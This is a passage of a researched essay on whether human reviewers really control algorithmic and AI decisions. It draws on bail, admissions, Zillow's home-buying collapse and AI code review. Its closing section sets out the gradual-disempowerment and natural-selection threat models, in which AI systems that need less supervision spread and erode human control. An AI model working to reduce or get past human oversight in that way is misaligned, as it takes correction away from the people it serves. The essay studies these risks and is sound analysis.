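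The chance to make changes raised the share of choices that favoured the model by seven percentage points. It also raised people's confidence in their final predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, even though those predictions were less accurate. Given that confidence, these monitors would probably have told a manager that the review was working.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges are professionals with real authority, and the law gives them a measurable task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode the recommendation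 18% of the time.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could base this estimate on the records of judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

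Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin.

Better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

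Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much better than they could identify which judges were good, because most judges had too few cases. This makes it hard to let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm. A company with 20 loan officers would have the same difficulty unless it tracked many overrides by each officer.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

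Bail might be an unusually bad case for human judgment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for a general pattern by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results across these different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average results by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

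| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The person alone, in tasks where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, in tasks where the AI was better | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and people 55%, but together they scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to distrust the AI. Firms usually automate a decision because the software is better at it, so their reviewers will tend to resemble the people judging hotel reviews.

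In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Their results were better, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. Showing people the AI's confidence or reasons made no significant difference.

These are averages, and it could make sense for a firm to accept slightly worse ordinary decisions if human reviewers caught disasters. But they may not, since the monitors in Switzerland corrected the largest errors least often.

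### Admissions officers and an arbitrary score

Experienced staff don't always follow a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. The researchers built two equally defensible models, which differed only in the years of past applications they were trained on. Each model rated applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10. The two disagreed about 73% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

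If the officers had deferred to the score, applicants would have gained from being shown with the higher of their two scores. The higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment could rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but not an effect of about one point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still have raised their chances by about a quarter.

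The result is evidence against strong automation bias at a university where officers also read recommendation letters that the models hadn't seen and where nobody used the score as a cut-off. It doesn't show that review gave the officers control because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they may have corrected for the score's weaknesses or mostly ignored it. Ignoring a score protects applicants from its errors, but then the university gets little benefit from it.

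### How review can excuse a bad system

Ineffective human review may be worse than useless if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes this argument after surveying 41 laws, proposals and official documents. These policies ask people to catch errors and bias, but most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts responsibility from the leaders who bought it to the staff who work with it.

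Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, despite worries about its accuracy, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence and must be accurate if it does, and that letting judges use discretion doesn't make it accurate.

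In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more careful detective might have prevented this arrest, but someone else had made the decision to rely on such a system.

Green's argument is strong against using a reviewer as a substitute for a good system. It is weaker against adopting imperfect algorithms, because the realistic alternative is often a person with no algorithm, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' data people did worse without an algorithm than with one. Green accepts that algorithms can help but doesn't want them to run unsupervised. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to publish its reasons, with evidence that the planned oversight works,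 and win public approval. A company could require the same evidence from its managers before it counts a reviewer as a safeguard.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its designers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

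The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is her main historical case. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found wider problems with how the plant worked, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

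The operators made the accident worse, and the automatic safety system would have done better without them. But managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, and engineers had designed a control room that misled its users. Both groups had more control over the risk than the staff on duty that night. An employee who approves hundreds of an AI agent's requests a day could end up in much the same position, signing off on every decision without a practical way to check most of them.

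### What reviewers can add

Some reviewers can contribute, usually because they can learn things the system can't. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of dropping out, and advisers met them and decided how to help. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles or career plans. The statistical test behind this estimate can't prove that the advisers' choices helped. Students in the programme graduated more often, but they also got more intensive advice in general, and none of the ten other institutions in the trial had a significant benefit.

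Lee and colleagues also summarize a study of a child welfare hotline, where staff followed the algorithm less often when it displayed a wrong risk score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Hotline staff can draw on what callers tell them, while the Swiss monitors had no equivalent source of information.

Expertise can help too. In a randomized trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI's responses. That figure excludes any they missed, but they usually spotted such details, and the doctors and the AI together made fewer errors overall.

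Another reply to the critics is that a responsible person has value even if they never catch an error. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan can ask that person for an explanation and argue with them. A person who must answer for a system also has a reason to insist on proper testing before it runs. These are good reasons to make somebody responsible, but they don't show that it should be the employee who reviews cases at the end of the process. The executive who chose the system, set its limits and decided how many cases each reviewer handles would usually be a fairer choice, and has more power to prevent the next failure.

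### When review gives control

Together, the experiments and accidents suggest that effective reviewers need enough time, independent information, practice, the authority to refuse without penalty, and a safe state to return to, meaning a harmless outcome if they refuse.

Independent information can include the reviewer's own first impression. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated criminal cases in which wrong AI advice distorted people's judgments more when they saw it before making up their own minds. A firm can ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. This takes longer, so it suits a few important decisions better than thousands of small ones.

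Reviewers need mistakes to practice on, and a good system produces few, so a firm can plant some. If it slips 20 false invoices into the queue and staff catch 12, their true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. With 100 false invoices and 60 caught, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Either result is more informative about how well staff review than a log of their signatures, and telling them what they missed helps them learn.

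*Authority to refuse* depends on what happens to people who use it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that algorithmic recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges who follow a recommendation get less blame if the defendant reoffends. Public pressure doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

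Reviewers also need an alternative before they can refuse a recommendation. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to basic shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers made exceptions to their usual rule in favour of one type of housing more often when places of that type had just opened up. A caseworker who has the right to override has little real authority when no other housing is available.

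A supplier's request to change its bank details can meet all five conditions, but bail decisions meet almost none of them, at least in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

| Condition | Approving a supplier's new bank account | Deciding on bail |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The next payment is days away | Judges usually decide before a hearing that lasts under five minutes |
| Independent information | The approver phones the supplier on a number the company already had | Judges rely mostly on a written report, though it includes facts that the score leaves out |
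| Practice | The company plants false requests and tells staff which ones they missed | Judges see many cases but never learn how the people they detained would have behaved |
| Refusal without penalty | Company policy protects staff who delay a payment to check it | The public may blame a judge who releases someone against the recommendation |
| Safe state | The money stays in the company's account | There is none, since detention harms the defendant and release may endanger others |

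The company's advantage comes mainly from its staff having a harmless way to say no, rather than from how clever they are. An ordinary clerk with a telephone can stop this kind of fraud, while most trained judges made the algorithm's decisions worse. A court could give judges more time and show them the results of their past decisions, which might bring more of them up to the standard of the best 10%, but they still wouldn't have a harmless way to say no. Tyler Capital's staff could stop trading when they could no longer see what their software was doing. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no similarly safe option, because holding fire against a real missile could have killed them.

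## Will competition push people out of these decisions?

A company may stop using human reviewers, even ones who catch most mistakes, because its competitors manage without them. Competition can push people out of decisions through speed, cost, the volume of AI output, and the growth of firms that delegate decisions to AI. These pressures often act together, but each needs different conditions.

### Four kinds of pressure

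Speed matters when whoever acts first gets the business. A homeowner who has to move next month may accept the first reasonable offer, so a buyer whose staff take two days to approve an offer will lose some houses to one that answers in an hour. In stock trading, the advantage of speed is so large that high-speed firms stopped having people approve individual orders. Good candidates for chief executive will wait, so a company choosing one is under much less pressure to decide quickly.

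Cost matters even when nobody needs a fast decision. Suppose software makes a decision for 5 cents and a reviewer then spends $4 worth of time checking it. The reviewer accounts for almost 99% of the total cost, and a rival without one can charge up to $4 less. When the software also cost $4, the reviewer accounted for half. As software gets cheaper, reviewers make up a larger share of the cost even if their pay hasn't changed.

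Higher volume can push people out of decisions without anyone choosing to remove them. If AI lets a company triple its output but the company hires only 50% more reviewers, each reviewer has half as much time per item. The company can still require a person to approve everything, but each approval will involve less scrutiny.

Competition can make human review less common even if no firm changes its policy, because market share can shift to firms that delegate. Suppose ten firms of equal size compete. Nine review every decision, while the tenth delegates them all and grows by 20% a year as the others stand still. After ten years the tenth firm makes about 41% of the industry's decisions, and the share reviewed by humans has fallen from 90% to about 59%. For this to happen, delegation must work better than review, or at least look better for long enough.

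### The price of making customers wait

The invented firm that reviews 1,000 decisions a day at $4 each gained $53,060 a day from review when 2% of decisions were wrong and each error cost $5,000. That calculation left out delay. Suppose review takes a day and the firm has to give each customer a discount for waiting. Suppose also that it earns $150 per decision before paying for errors, review and discounts, so it would make $50,000 a day without review.

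| Discount per customer | Daily cost of delay | Net effect of review | Daily profit with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | +$53,060 | $103,060 |
| $20 | $20,000 | +$33,060 | $83,060 |
| $60 | $60,000 | −$6,940 | $43,060 |
| $120 | $120,000 | −$66,940 | −$16,940 |

If every rival also takes a day, customers can't get faster service elsewhere and the discount is zero. The discount rises as rivals drop review. Once it passes about $53 per customer, the firm would earn more without review. Between $53 and $103, the firm can still keep review if its owners accept less profit. Above $103 it loses money every day, so it must eventually drop review, speed it up or close. The reviewers catch the same 12 errors a day throughout, so the fall in profit comes only from what other firms do.

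The firm can do better than reviewing every decision or none if its software can identify the doubtful ones. Suppose the software flags 100 decisions a day, and these contain half of the errors. Reviewing only those, and giving each of the 100 customers who wait a $60 discount, gains the firm about $23,300 a day. With a $120 discount, it gains about $17,300. Pressure for speed may therefore reduce review more often than it eliminates it, though this depends on the software flagging the decisions it is likely to get wrong.

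### Zillow's race to buy houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying, repairing and reselling houses in 2018. Investors who later sued the company describe this business, Zillow Offers, in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Zillow entered the market well behind a rival, Opendoor. In 2019 Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company was "racing to scale" in a market that might turn out to be "winner take most". A firm that believes the winner will take most of the market has a reason to loosen its checks before its rivals do.

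According to the complaint, Zillow originally arrived at an offer in roughly these steps:

1. Software estimated the current value of the house.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted the estimate.
3. Other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.
4. If the owner liked the initial offer, inspectors worked out the repairs, and Zillow deducted their cost from the final offer.

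From February 2021, Zillow used its software's estimate directly as the initial offer on some houses, and by June about 900,000 were eligible. Zillow wanted to make its money from fees, not resale, so it aimed for a return within two percentage points of zero on each house. In the first quarter of 2021 it made 5.5% before interest, well above that range. House prices were rising fast and Zillow's offers were too low, so owners turned them down, and it bought only 1,856 houses, fewer than it had planned.

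The account of what happened next comes mainly from current and former employees. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that the complaint quotes, reported that a senior vice president called the shortfall "code red". Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", which staff took as a pun on catching up with Opendoor. It built automatic add-ons into its pricing system, one of which could raise an offer by up to 7%. Analysts whose job was to confirm prices found that the system routinely overrode them.

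One former analyst told the investors' lawyers that he could change other figures in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He recalled pricing a house at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. He said that by September add-ons applied to about 90% of offers, and that analysts complained but the machine-learning team insisted the amounts were correct. Zillow's purchases rose to 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third.

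A Zillow employee in California told Business Insider that sellers were accepting 74% of offers, although executives had wanted between 50% and 60%. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said, according to Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021). The high acceptance rate was a warning, because sellers are most likely to accept when the buyer is paying too much.

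The outcome is better documented than the cause. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the SEC, the company stopped signing new contracts to buy houses on 18 October and decided on 2 November to close the business. It wrote down its houses by $407.9 million because it had "unintentionally" paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The segment containing Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax, and Zillow planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. It blamed unpredictable house prices, a lack of capacity, and an unusual housing and labour market. The filing's discussion of the closure does not mention Project Ketchup.

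No court has yet established that the add-ons caused the losses. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes the investors' account without ruling on whether it is true.

### Software, managers or sellers?

Journalists disagree about what went wrong. Fortune (2022) reported that Zillow's algorithm struggled to predict prices in the overheated market of spring 2021. *The House That Zillow Built*, a Bloomberg Businessweek article, cites employees and competitors who did not think bad data or faulty code caused the business to fail. Both accounts could be partly right. If the algorithm's estimates lagged behind rising prices, managers had some reason to raise them, and they may then have raised them too much for too long.

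The reported add-ons were at least large enough to matter. Zillow sold its houses for an average of $387,600 in 2021, and 7% of that is about $27,000. A 7% add-on for all 9,680 houses it bought in the third quarter would have totaled about $260 million. This is only a rough comparison with the write-down, because some add-ons were smaller and others larger, and rising prices may have justified part of them.

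Darden's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school case, suggests another cause, *adverse selection*. Suppose the software values half of all houses 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, so that it is right on average. But owners know their houses, and if they accept only offers that are at least fair, Zillow overpays by 5% on every house it buys.

In early 2021, Zillow's executives pointed out that houses whose owners had refused its offer later sold for within 1% of that offer. This check could not detect the problem, because it only showed that the offers were accurate for houses Zillow hadn't bought. An analyst who looked at each house before Zillow bought it was better placed to notice the problem, so it mattered that the system could overrule her.

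If the employees' account is right, competition removed a useful check but did not hand the decision to a machine. Managers overruled both the software and the analysts with an add-on that the analysts had to accept. The analysts still formally confirmed prices, but whoever set the add-on had the real authority. So a company with people in charge at the top can still lose the employees who know when a price is wrong.

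### A quick punishment and an unclear lesson

Zillow's mistakes hurt it quickly. The business collapsed no more than about eight months after the first add-ons, which employees date to between March and June 2021. Over the year to November, Zillow's market value fell from a peak of $48 billion to $16 billion, according to Darden.

The lesson for other firms is less obvious. Someone who blames the software will want more analysts, while someone who blames the managers may want fewer people interfering with the software. Opendoor has gone further with automation. Inman's *Opendoor Pushes AI Pivot Amid Stock Volatility* (2026) reports that the company uses AI to assess houses faster and with fewer manual steps. Its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, said that AI had helped it expand from serving about one in three homeowners to nearly all of them outside Alaska and Hawaii. According to RISMedia's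 *Opendoor positive on achieving goals despite mixed earnings report* (2026), he acknowledged that people would expect such growth to bring "sloppy underwriting" but said the opposite had happened.

Early results gave him some support. In the first quarter of 2026, Opendoor signed more than 5,000 contracts to buy houses, twice as many as in the previous quarter, and its margin rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, according to Online Marketplaces' *Opendoor Q1 2026* (2026). The share of its houses that had been on the market for over 120 days fell from 33% to 10%. Opendoor may have learned to watch for unsold houses without concluding that it needed more people to check prices. It is too early to tell whether that is enough, because Opendoor is growing fast and any losses on its many recent purchases would not show up yet.

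Houses sell within months, so overpaying for them shows up fairly soon, but other mistakes take much longer to show up. In the version of the invented example with two errors a day, one error in 10,000 cost $50 million. Until that disaster happened, a firm without reviewers would be $994 a day better off than a firm with them. It would have a 69% chance of going five years without a disaster, and by then it might have taken many customers from the more careful firm. Competition rewards luck as well as good judgment, and when disasters are rare, it can take decades to tell which one made a firm successful.

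### When code outgrows its reviewers

Output has grown faster than review at a mid-sized software company that did not intend to remove its reviewers. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, monthly changes submitted per active developer had risen from 21 to 44.

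| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All code changes, as a multiple | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review changes, as a multiple | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the company's output grew faster. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Late in the study, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

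The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were not noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs. That is some evidence that automated review made up for the lost human review, or that much of the human review had caught little. But He's team point out that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms might see a smaller rise in output.

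The amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools recorded 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions ready for people to use). People still had to review the code, put it together and decide when to release it.

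The researchers estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort was 0.25, meaning each is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code and human effort, doubling both doubles finished output. Doubling the code alone raises it by only about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by just 26%.

Such a bottleneck makes the people in it valuable, but it also gives their employer a strong reason to bypass them. Once code costs almost nothing, a faster approval may be worth more to the firm than another programmer. But skipping review may gain the firm little. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use of new apps in any of the four. A firm that skips review to release more apps won't take customers from a more careful rival if nobody wants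 the extra apps.

### Does competition steadily erode human control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that these pressures could eventually leave people with little influence over society through a series of small steps, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. Companies and governments now have to consider people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, they need people less and have less reason to serve them. Losing influence in one area can then weaken people's influence in another, as when companies that have replaced staff with AI use the profits to lobby for looser rules. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, because refusing would mean falling behind.

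Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones, and so the systems that get more done with less supervision spread. This can happen even if no manager wants less human control, much as the tenth firm came to dominate its industry while the other nine kept their policies.

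*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it takes effect will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. If so, there should be time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

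The cases support, with exceptions, the view of Kapoor and his co-authors that automation will be slow. Amazon's executives were determined to automate their retail managers' decisions, and it still took them years. Many firms with AI agents reported tightening approval in 2026. But the software company cut the share of changes with human review by 21 percentage points in less than a year. It could move that quickly because it only had to let reviewers fall behind.

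Evidence that change is slow doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because a slow change can still become a large one. Their argument fits trading best, where firms that approved each order by hand could not compete in high-speed markets. It fits nuclear launch worst, since no nuclear power is known to have given up that decision. Zillow falls in between. Competition weakened a check there, and losses then ended its home-buying business, but its main rival kept automating.

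The two sides would learn most from what organizations do after an accident. If organizations usually put people back, the loss of human control partly corrects itself. Citigroup responded to its $444 billion typing error with an automatic limit on the value of an order, which was probably the better choice. After a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Navy jet, commanders did put people back, but getting permission to fire often took too long to stop a ballistic missile. People often return to set limits rather than to review each decision, which is still a form of control, but one that far fewer people have.

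### What can keep people in place

A rule that binds every rival deals with the problem most directly. In the invented example, if the law required all firms to review, no competitor could offer a faster answer. The discount would fall to zero, and review would again be worth $53,060 a day. Rivals who privately agreed to answer more slowly might break competition law, so a government usually has to make the rule.

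The evidence that such rules work is mixed. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the automatic suspensions that broke EU law, but the regulator imposed the fine four years after the period the fine covered. A rule also gives little protection if customers can go to a firm in another country. A limit is probably easier to enforce than a human review, because an inspector can test whether software blocks an oversized order but can't easily test whether an employee thinks about each decision before approving it.

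Insurance could help with disasters that are too rare for one firm to learn from. In the version of the example with a $50 million error about every fourteen years, the expected loss is about $3.7 million a year. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would save about $2.2 million of that, but on ordinary days they cost the firm about $360,000 a year more than they save. An insurer with many such clients could see the pattern and charge firms with effective reviewers up to $2.2 million a year less. Review would then pay for itself every year instead of once in fourteen years. But an insurer might just as easily require an automatic cap, and it is unclear whether, or how much, insurers consider human review when setting premiums.

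Liability can take years to settle. Investors sued Zillow in 2021, and the court let them proceed as a group in August 2024. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), and Zillow (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court. The case also concerns what Zillow told its shareholders, not whether it should have listened to its analysts, so a company could remove the same check, disclose the change honestly and avoid this kind of claim. Lawsuits by people directly harmed by a decision give a firm a better reason to keep human review, if those people can find out what happened.

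Customers could keep people in place by paying for human judgment. If each customer of the invented firm would pay $10 more for a reviewed decision, that would offset $10 of the discount. The cases show little sign of this demand. Most job applicants who had the choice preferred the AI interviewer, and Zillow's sellers gained when the company stopped listening to its analysts, because it overpaid them. Customers also can't easily tell whether a reviewer has looked at their case, so a firm could charge for human judgment when the reviewer only signs off. Demand is likely to be strongest where customers meet the person who decides, as they do with a doctor or a lawyer.

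Mutual fear of accidents seems to keep people in nuclear command, where acting faster gains a country little, but it has not kept people approving individual trades. A crash can hurt every trading firm, yet each firm gains from being fast and bears only part of the damage it causes. A company has good reason to keep having people approve an automated agent's largest payments, because it would lose its own money if one were wrong. It has much less reason to keep reviewers who mainly protect outsiders, such as wrongly suspended drivers, so regulators or courts have to apply the pressure to keep them.
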